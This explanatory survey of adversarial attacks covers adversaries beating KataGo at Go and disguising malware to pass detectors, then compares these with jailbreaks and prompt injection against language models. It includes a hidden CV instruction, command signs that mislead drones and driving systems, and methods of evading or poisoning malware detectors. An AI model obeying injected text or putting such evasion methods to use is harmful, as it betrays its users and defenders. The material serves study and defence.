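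Bought likes could also help a post without raising its position in the feed, by making it look popular to the people who see it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of position from that of visible popularity. Its 585 participants browsed screenshots of a popular Reddit feed. The researchers rotated the same posts through different positions and either showed or hid the vote and comment counts. A platform could separate the two effects in a similar way by passing fake likes to its ranking system without displaying them.

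Running a test of this kind on a live platform would break the centre's own rules, because it works only if real people see the posts. The platform itself could run the test offline, as it could with a shilling attack. It would recalculate old feeds with and without a known batch of fake likes, then count how many people would have seen different posts. Like other tests on fixed data, this would miss any real likes that the promoted posts went on to attract.

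## Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo, a free program, plays the board game Go better than any human. Since 2022, researchers have trained opponents that reliably beat it but lose to most amateurs. Researchers can measure these attacks by playing thousands of games against their own copy of the program and counting its losses, whereas outsiders can seldom measure what an attack on a social platform achieves.

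### How KataGo chooses a move

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty crossings, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can never fill both. Players may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. In the experiments described here, a player scored one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty crossing that only their stones surrounded.

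KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search then plays out possible moves and replies. Each visit follows one line of play and adds one position to the record. At every step, it picks the move with the highest total of

V + α · P · √N ÷ (1 + n).

Here V is the average estimated chance of winning after that move, and P is the network's probability for it. n is the number of times the search has visited the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

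Suppose α is 1 and N is 100. A natural-looking move with P = 0.6 and V = 0.95 has had 90 visits, so its total is 0.95 + 0.6 × 10 ÷ 91, or about 1.02. An untried, odd-looking move has P = 0.01 and an assumed V of 0.85, so its total is 0.95 and the search doesn't try it yet. When N is a little over 200, the odd move's total exceeds the natural move's, and the search tries it. More search therefore corrects some of the network's mistakes, but the network's outputs determine which moves are searched first.

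KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network plays better with search than alone, so training the network to predict the search's choices improves both. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that beyond about 128 search visits per move it plays better than any human.

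### An opponent trained to beat one program

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one fixed program. It can affect the program's input only by making legal moves, so the attack is limited by the rules of the game rather than by a perturbation budget. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues used this threat model against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. Most other attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards through trial and error) directly alter what the agent observes, much as a pixel attack alters a photograph.

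Wang and colleagues first released their work on KataGo in 2022. They assumed grey-box access, in which the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights. They trained an adversary using KataGo's own training method, with two main changes. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it also took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network, because the adversary was a weak player and its own guesses would have been wrong.

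The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early versions of KataGo and moved to later ones when it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits per move.

Training the strongest adversary took about 2,223 days on a V100 graphics card, or 14% of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher estimate for KataGo and puts the share at 10%.

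### The passing trick and the scoring objection

The first successful adversary took only 20 days of graphics-card time to train and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It took one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Two human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, so KataGo would have won easily. But the computer rules counted those stones as alive, so KataGo got no points for the areas around them.

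Some Go players objected that this exploited a scoring rule and that KataGo had behaved sensibly by human standards. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play and that its training had included these rules. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that between a few per cent and 20% of the training games used very similar rules. The network's estimated chance of winning was also over 99.5% after its last move in games it almost always lost. The trick was still a minor weakness because it stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move.

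The second attack answered the objection more convincingly. The researchers barred KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside territory that was already safe, and the first adversary then lost every game. They trained another adversary against this version, and it learned to win by capturing a large group of stones. A capture on that scale decides the game under any scoring rules. The new adversary also beat ordinary KataGo without the restriction on passing:

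| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The last row comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. At that setting, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

### Why a ring of stones fools the network

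In a typical game, the adversary places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, joining its own stones into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring and captures it. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189 with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. A person can usually escape by capturing the small group inside the ring first. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

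The network seems to respond to the ring itself. The researchers took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. The change affected the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

Wu offers a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026). Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually fill it. This shortcut can fail when a group loops back on itself, because the stones on either side of the eye also connect the long way round. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups. Wu's example shows how a local rule can go wrong,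 but it does not fully explain the error behind the attack. The rule makes a ring look weaker than it is, whereas the attack works because KataGo overestimates the safety of its ring.

### Beginners, an expert and other programs

The ring adversary beats KataGo after a fraction of KataGo's training, but it is a weak Go player. A member of the research team who was new to Go played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also put it on KGS, a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month and earned a novice's rank. It planned its moves as if people would reply like KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but a strong player could have beaten novices without predicting their replies accurately.

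The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had expected such loops to become rare among very strong players of games like Go.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS, an independently run version of KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

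The trained adversary was much less successful against other programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both of which play better than people. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. Pelrine could adapt his play and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method successfully against ELF OpenGo, Sai and even FineArt, whose code is not public.

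### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits per move.

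Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The table gives win rates for adversaries trained against each program. The last column compares the adversary's total training with the program's.

| Program | Adversary wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | – | 10% |
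| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 version of KataGo had extra training on ring positions but still had the weakness. It lost more often than the December 2023 version, but the two faced different adversaries, so the figures do not show that KataGo had become easier to beat. The adversary that beat the newer version used larger, longer rings.

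The December 2023 version also had an unrelated weakness. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The adversary using this attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, enough search to play better than any human, but it did much worse when KataGo searched more.

In the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training a copy of KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved copy. The final copy rarely lost to the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new adversary that had played none of the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made low-compute attacks much less effective against a program that searches deeply.

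It also seems to have made the program worse at ordinary Go. With equal search, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final copy. Robust image classifiers are similarly less accurate on ordinary images, although Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no basic conflict between playing well and resisting attacks.

The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. Most layers in such a network combine information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that it might therefore learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with that design. They estimated that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

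The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table is high because the transformer had relatively little training and the figure includes all the training of the original adversary. The further training alone took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

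Convolution is therefore not the only cause, though network design may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolution with a transformer and cuts the error in recognising circular patterns from 2.58 to 1.07. Tseng and colleagues describe this network design as more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

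Researchers suspect that self-play leaves Go programs vulnerable to weak opponents. A program that plays only against copies of itself has little reason to explore strange positions that neither side would normally create. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but that guarantee does not apply to a program that has practised only a tiny fraction of possible positions.

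### Why more search helps but does not solve the problem

KataGo would never make a mistake if it could search every line of play to the end, but its search is limited and relies on the network's estimates. In a ring attack, those estimates often stay wrong until just before the capture, so the search has to follow the right line almost to that point. If it tried ten moves at every turn, looking three moves ahead would take 1,000 positions, and eight moves ahead 100 million. KataGo's search is far more selective, but the number of positions it must examine still rises steeply with each extra move.

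Wang and colleagues examined ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. For each game, they took the last position that KataGo could still have won and had it search again with more visits. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

Those games came from an earlier adversary, trained against opponents using at most 256 visits. The final adversary set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves in the games with less search. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. These positions were especially hard, since KataGo had already misplayed them with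 a deep search, but they show that no practical amount of search would remove the weakness.

The measured win rates may also understate KataGo's vulnerability. The adversary planned as if KataGo did not search, so it sometimes delayed a capture until KataGo escaped. Against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine of 50 games, after holding a winning position in five of them. When the researchers let it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five.

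### Other games, and KataGo in 2026

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Researchers have had to adapt the method for other games. In a cooperative game, an attacker trained to lower the team's score can refuse to play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that every agent scored zero with such a partner in a coin-collecting game because the partner collected no coins, so the scores gave no information about the agents. The paper's method allows only attackers whose behaviour would make sense with some partner. These attackers found real weaknesses, and training against them made agents more robust.

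Researchers can also look for weaknesses without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches directly for varied game situations in which trained agents fail. It uses neither gradients nor further training, so it avoids much of the computation that the Go attacks required. The computation needed to train adversaries also limits defenders. In the nine-round experiment, it was 18 times the amount needed to train the defences, which restricted how many attacks the program could learn from.

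A related attack targets models that generate a game one move at a time and may produce illegal moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) describes an attacker that, as in Go, plays only legal moves. It checks each one and picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. If the most likely illegal reply has a probability of 2% after one move and 30% after another, the attacker plays the second.

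In April 2026, KataGo's training website announced a large new network, which it lists as the strongest with a reliable rating. The project has also released transformer networks. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither announcement reports a test against ring attacks, and the earlier transformer lost to them, so the new ones may not resist them either.

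In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, because of the examples added to its training. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings differ in size, liberties, eyes and how they interact with nearby groups, so there are too many combinations for hand-made examples to cover. People usually understand the idea after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

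Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks more efficiently, so that a program can train against many more of them, and training it against a varied population of opponents. They also suggest updating the program while attackers are still learning to beat it. All the Go adversaries described here trained against fixed versions of their targets, so a program that learned from its losses would be harder to attack.

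## Programs altered to pass malware detectors

The adversaries in Go could influence KataGo only through legal moves. People who disguise malware (software written to spy, steal or do damage) must instead ensure that the altered program still runs and does its harm. This rules out many changes that would otherwise fool a detector, but enough remain to defeat many machine-learning detectors. Leading antivirus products have been harder to fool.

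### From a file to a score

Antivirus products have long relied on signatures, which are byte patterns taken from known malware. Signatures often miss new malware, so companies add models that learn from examples. Most of these models use static analysis, which examines a file without running it.

Software first turns the file into a list of numbers, called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used set of 2,568 features for Windows programs, including the file's size, the Windows functions it uses, how often each byte value occurs, details of any digital signature, and matches for 76 text patterns. The model combines the features into a score, and the detector flags the file if the score is above a threshold.

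A detector's threshold sets the balance between missed malware and false alarms. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that the model released with EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of malicious test files when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. At that rate, a company with 100,000 harmless files would get 1,000 false alarms.

### Why the best change may match no real file

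An attacker can't set each byte of a program separately, as they can each colour value in a photograph, because one wrong change can stop the program from working. Yet adding thousands of bytes in a harmless place may make no difference to what the program does, and the victim never looks at them. A threat model for malware therefore has to list the kinds of change allowed, instead of setting a small perturbation budget ε like the one that keeps a photograph recognisable.

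Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, separate two kinds of attack. Let φ be the feature mapping, which turns a file z into its features x = φ(z), and let f be the detector's score. A feature-space attack changes only the list of numbers:

δ* = arg min over δ of f(x + δ), within set limits on δ.

A problem-space attack looks for a change T to the file itself:

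T* = arg min over T of f(φ(T(z))),

where T has to meet four conditions.

| Condition | What it means for malware |
|---|---|
| Available changes | The attacker has a way to make the change, such as adding code |
| Preserved function | The altered program passes tests showing that it still does the same thing |
| Plausibility | An analyst who inspects the program finds nothing odd |
| Resistance to preprocessing | The change survives clean-up steps, such as the removal of unused code |

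Suppose a detector gives each program the score

s = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.2x₃ − 0.6x₄ − 0.5x₅ − 3

and flags it if s is positive. The features are the number of file-encryption functions (x₁), remote servers contacted (x₂), libraries loaded (x₃) and printing functions (x₄), and whether there is a help page (x₅, either 0 or 1). A piece of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, has the features (2, 1, 5, 0, 0) and a score of 3.

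Reducing x₁ lowers the score fastest. Removing both encryption functions would bring the score to −1, but the program would no longer be ransomware. The attacker can deliberately add only to x₄ and x₅. In theory, adding five printing functions and a help page would be enough, giving (2, 1, 5, 5, 1) and a score of −0.5.

The attacker cannot build that file, however, because the printing functions need three more libraries. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products side-effect features. With the libraries included, the file becomes (2, 1, 8, 5, 1), which scores 0.1, so the detector still flags it. Adding a sixth printing function from the same libraries would lower the score to −0.5.

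With a real detector, the attacker usually can't calculate these side effects in advance or follow a gradient from the features back to the file, so they have to try workable changes to the file and measure the results. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack can succeed only if some feature-space attack works within the limits. A successful feature-space attack guarantees a successful problem-space attack only when the attacker can set the features freely.

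They also showed that attackers can meet the conditions fairly easily on Android phones. Their program took working pieces of code from harmless apps and added them to malicious ones. When given full details of the detector, it evaded both DREBIN, a well-known linear model, and a version hardened against attack, taking only minutes per app.

### The Cylance case

In 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a company in Sydney, found a similar weakness in CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network. The network relied heavily on text inside files and strongly favoured text from one harmless program. Adding such text to malware could outweigh the evidence against it without changing what the malware did, much as the help page does in the toy detector.

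TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports the researchers' claim that their method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. They called it a universal bypass.

The company learned of the problem on 18 July, the day it became public. Three days later, Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company added tamper checks to the software that extracts features and strengthened the model to detect when some features had too much influence. It also removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

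The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85% for the bypass, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at 50%, an unskilled attacker could soon have found a file that worked. The centre expected the fix to stop the published method but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for other methods. It advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside learned models.

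### Old models, new models and finished products

Results on current malware depend heavily on which detector researchers attack. Košťál and Jureček ran five programs that automatically alter Windows malware and kept the best result for each file. In one collection, 98.4% of the files that a 2018 model had originally caught evaded it after being altered. The programs seldom succeeded against the EMBER2024 model. Most of the ten leading antivirus products the researchers selected also resisted well, although some other products were easy to evade. The researchers did not check that the altered files still worked, so some apparent successes may be broken files.

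*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested Android malware detectors using 224,965 apps from Google Play. The attacks could add as many as 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could disguise at least 95.7% of the malware that ordinary detectors had caught, except for one detector where the figure was 64.4%. Adding pieces at random, with no knowledge of the detector's features, still worked 62.3% of the time on average. The test was severe because the researchers calculated each piece's effect on the features in advance instead of building and running every altered app.

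An attacker may need to fool only the weakest part of a finished product. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Gmail, which checks attachments for signatures and then sends them to scanners that specialise in particular file types. A model called Magika helps identify the file type. Google had published the version of Magika that Gmail used, so the researchers had white-box access to it.

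Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the type of malicious files in 90% of cases. A malicious PDF might then go to the scanner for Windows programs, which isn't designed to recognise it. The 90% figure is Magika's error rate, not the share of malware delivered, but the researchers also showed that altered files could get through the whole system. Google has since deployed a stronger version of the model. A well-resourced attacker needs to change 50 bytes to fool this version 20% of the time.

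Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, 2026) built their own three-stage malware detector to measure what each stage contributes. It checks the file against 236 signatures, then applies a static model, and finally classifies how the file behaves when run in an emulator, a program that imitates Windows.

In the most robust version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker knew and avoided them. One reason is that content borrowed from a harmless program can match a signature. Signatures are hard to keep secret because many products store them on the customer's computer.

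Observing behaviour added little in these tests, although it ought to help most because a disguised program still does the same harm. The behaviour model was less accurate than the static one, and in general malware can hide its actions when it detects an artificial environment. To save time, most versions of the product also skipped the emulator when the static model was confident, so an attacker who made that model confidently wrong avoided the third stage.

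The version that sent every unflagged file to the emulator was the most robust, but it took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most others. The fastest version to train caught about 96% of ordinary malware with about 1% false alarms, but its behaviour stage stopped almost no attacks. None of the attacks targeted the behaviour model directly, so a real attacker might do better against all versions.

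### Features that can only raise suspicion

Since attackers find it easier to add to a program than to remove parts it needs, a detector can refuse to treat any addition as a sign of innocence. In a monotonic model,

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Replacing the negative weights in the toy detector with zero makes it monotonic:

s = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.2x₃ − 3.

The original ransomware still scores 3, and the disguised version, with its three extra libraries, scores 3.6. But a harmless backup program may also encrypt files, contact a server, offer printing and include a help page. If its features are (2, 1, 8, 6, 1), the old detector gave it −0.5 and the new one gives it 3.6. Any threshold low enough to catch the original ransomware would also flag the backup program.

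The features must also be ones that the attacker can raise but not lower. The share of a file made up of a particular byte does not qualify, because adding other bytes lowers it. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) tested monotonic decision trees on the older EMBER features, which include such shares, and the trees resisted only 73.5% of attacks. With 40 features chosen to be hard to reduce, the trees resisted every attack, but their AUC was only 76.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

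Ordinary decision trees on the same 40 features resisted 99.0% of attacks and had an AUC of 92.3%. The choice of features therefore accounted for nearly all the robustness in this test, and monotonicity added one point of robustness while lowering AUC by 16 points. Monotonicity also guarantees robustness against stronger attacks of the same kind, which matters because each attack here was limited to 60 seconds.

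Herzog and colleagues compared ordinary and monotonic versions of several Android detectors. They used the F1 score, which falls with both missed malware and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × malware caught ÷ (2 × malware caught + false alarms + malware missed).

A detector that catches 40 of 100 malicious apps and wrongly flags 60 harmless ones has an F1 of 80 ÷ 200, or 40%.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version |
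|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| Largest-value network (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% |

No attack that only added code got past any of the monotonic versions. MalSets, the group's own design, lost the smallest share of its F1, about 20%. The linear detector lost 23%, but fewer F1 points in absolute terms. MalSets converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position, so harmless additions can't cancel a strong sign of malice. Only its last step has to be monotonic.

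Whether MalSets is the better choice depends on how common attacks are. When attackers altered every malicious app and both versions were retrained each month, the ordinary version's F1 fell to 36.7%, or to 30.3% if the attackers also avoided human review. MalSets stayed at 38.4%. If the ordinary version's F1 fell in proportion to the share of malware altered, MalSets would do better only when that share exceeded roughly 55% to 85%. MalSets's guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or rewrite suspicious code.

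A compromise is to let harmless features lower the score, but only by a limited amount. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) sets such a limit for features that attackers can change easily, so that changing them cannot get a file classified as benign if the detector originally scored it as malicious with high confidence.

### Training on altered malware

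Adversarial training works for malware as it does for images, but the training examples should be real altered files. Using about 1,000 such files, Gimenez and colleagues raised the share of attacks their detectors resisted to about 95%, with no loss of AUC. The training and test attacks came from the same software package, so an unfamiliar attack might succeed more often.

Other experiments found drawbacks to adversarial training. In *REPLICANT* (2026), it lowered the average F1 of seven classifiers by 3.1 or 5.6 points in the first month, depending on which attack produced the training examples. But over the whole test period, four of the seven did better with it than without it, perhaps because the altered files resembled some later malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that stronger adversarial training made detectors miss more ordinary malware.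 One version that trained on altered files also took 3.2 times as long to update.

### Malware that changes without an attack on the detector

A detector becomes less accurate over time even if nobody tries to fool it. New ransomware might use an encryption library that did not exist when the detector was trained, so the toy detector would record x₁ as 0. Harmless programs change too, which can cause false alarms. Researchers call this concept drift, which *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) defines as a change over time in the relation between the inputs and what the model must predict. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, shows that standard models detect less malware over time. *McNdroid* (2026), which also covers 12 years, found that long-term change is difficult even for methods designed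 to adapt to it.

Researchers can separate drift from evasion by testing each new file before altering it. A malicious file that the detector already misses does not count as a success for the attack. In the larger collection used by Košťál and Jureček, the 2018 model missed about 58% of the malware before any alteration and 92.5% afterwards, so most of the final failures existed before the attack. The EMBER2024 model caught about 98% of the unaltered files, which suggests that the 2018 model missed so many largely because of its age, though its strict threshold probably contributed.

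EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. The makers of some files may have tested them against those products, while other files may simply have been new. These two causes overlap, because criminals often change their programs after antivirus products start to catch them.

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, and it can also help some detectors resist evasion. In tests by Herzog and colleagues, analysts labelled 400 apps a month, generally those the detector classified with the least confidence. When these included altered malware, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26% against one neural detector but stayed at 100% against DREBIN.

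The detector keeps missing new malware until its next update. Each update needs correct labels and gives attackers a chance to poison the training data. When Košťál and Jureček added altered malware labelled as harmless, making up 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered files that evaded the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

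## How these attacks differ from prompt attacks on language models

People who disguise malware have to keep it working, and an opponent of the Go program KataGo has to make legal moves. Someone who attacks a language model can usually write anything and often needs no mathematics.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A prompt is the material a language model receives before it answers, including the operator's instructions, the user's request and any accompanying documents. A prompt attack is content that leads the model to break its rules or to obey someone other than its user or operator.

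In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as help with building a bomb, and a jailbreak gets the model to comply anyway. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define jailbreaks as text inputs that bypass a model's safeguards to produce "harmful" content. They put "harmful" in quotation marks because harm has no formal definition.

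In prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider whose text reaches a model that somebody else is using. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may do so. According to David C, the problem arises because the developer joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into one prompt, and nothing in the model's design separates instructions from material to be processed. The model predicts the next word or part of a word from the whole prompt.

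### Six points of comparison

| | The earlier cases | Prompt attacks |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Pixels, road signs, training data, ratings, moves in a game or program files | Text, or a picture that the model interprets |
| What limits the change | A perturbation budget, the rules of a game, or the need for a program to keep working | Almost nothing in a jailbreak; in prompt injection, the content must reach the model and often escape people's notice |
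| How attackers find it | Mostly automatic search, using gradients or many trials | Mostly writing and revising by hand, with some automatic search |
| What counts as failure, and who judges | A wrong label, a lost game or a changed ranking, which a program can check | A harmful answer, which a person or another model judges, or a forbidden action, which a log may show |
| What skill it takes | Usually programming and machine learning | Usually clear writing and a feel for how models respond |
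| What a repair looks like | Retraining, better features, or a proof that covers small changes | Training on known attacks, filters, and limits on what the model can do |

Many of the other differences follow from the different limits on what an attacker may change. An altered photograph of a frog has to keep looking like a frog, because if the attacker swapped in a photograph of a truck, "truck" would be the correct answer. Researchers therefore keep the change small, and they know the correct label before the attack begins. A developer who never wants a language model to explain how to build a bomb doesn't care how far the request is from some original text. Prompt attacks therefore have no natural limit on the size of the change, and someone has to read each answer to decide whether it is harmful.

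Prompt injection is easier to judge. If an outsider's text is meant to make an AI assistant send an email, the tester can check whether the assistant sent it.

Attacks on non-language systems do not always take more skill than prompt attacks. Kellin Pelrine learned to beat Go programs by hand, and anyone with a few euros can buy fake likes. Jailbreaks can take a lot of expertise, and Rando and colleagues report that the best ones often come from human experts.

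David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and a carelessly built website runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately. David C sees no equivalent fix for language models and thinks there may never be one. David C advises developers to assume that outsiders can confuse the model and to limit the damage they can do. For example, a model that processes email from strangers should not have access to any tool that its owner would not give to those strangers.

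No complete defense exists for either image classifiers or chatbots. Robust accuracy measures an image classifier's remaining weakness, but chatbots have no comparable measure because nobody can list the inputs such a measure would have to cover.

### Crossing a boundary and obeying an instruction

In the three-number example, raising one value in a photograph changed its label from "e-cigarette" to "pen" because it moved the photograph's numbers across the boundary between the two categories. The altered photograph contains no instruction to label it a pen.

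Suppose the shop now uses a language model that reads each seller's description, and the seller adds a sentence telling the model to file the product under pens. The sentence works through its meaning, so a paraphrase or translation might work too. The model is following instructions, as its developers trained it to do, but this instruction comes from someone it should not obey.

The contrast is less sharp mathematically, because a language model also turns numbers into probabilities, and the seller's sentence raises the probability of "pen" above that of the other labels. Automatic searches for jailbreaks typically produce gibberish, which resembles an adversarial example more than an instruction. Jailbreaks also fit the contrast less well than prompt injection does, because the user is entitled to give the model instructions, and the model fails by accepting ones it should refuse.

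One way to sort attacks is by whether they would still work on a system that cannot follow instructions. Stickers on stop signs, ring attacks in Go and shilling would still work, but the hidden sentence in the CV would not, because a program that only counts years of experience would ignore it. If an attack depends on the system following instructions, the defender has to control whose text the model treats as instructions and what the model can do as a result.

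### Hard cases for the test

Readable text inside a picture can be either an evasion attack or a prompt attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes how CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, identifies an object by a handwritten label stuck to it, whatever the object looks like. The label is an evasion attack because CLIP cannot follow instructions. Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, can follow instructions but have the same weakness. In a benchmark of 99 of them, misleading text in the picture lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

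A written command is different. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) warns that vision-language models can follow instructions that appear inside images, which exposes assistants that browse the web or look through a camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs with short commands to mislead drones and driving systems built on these models. Their attack succeeded in up to 81.8% of attempts on a simulated driving system and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. They write that simpler vision networks are not vulnerable to such attacks, so by this test the attacks count as prompt attacks.

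But in one of their examples, a sign reading "Proceed" failed to make the driving system continue while pedestrians were crossing, and the same word in slightly different colours succeeded. The new colours may only have made the word easier for the model to read, or they may have affected its decision in the way an adversarial patch does. Testing a sign with the same colours and an unrelated word would help to separate these explanations. The group also reports that the attack works in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish, which suggests that the words' meaning accounts for much of the effect.

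Invisible pixel changes are clearly evasion when the attacker only wants the model to misreport what a picture shows. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that commercial models described the contents of a different picture. Their attack counts as evasion because they prepared the changes partly on CLIP and on DINOv2, a vision-only model, and neither can follow instructions.

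An image jailbreak uses the same kind of pixel change to make a model answer harmful requests. The test classes this as a prompt attack because a system that can't follow instructions can't comply with a request. That label is misleading here, since a defender might search the picture for a hidden message that doesn't exist. The attacker's goal is similar to that of a text jailbreak, but the method is gradient descent on pixels.

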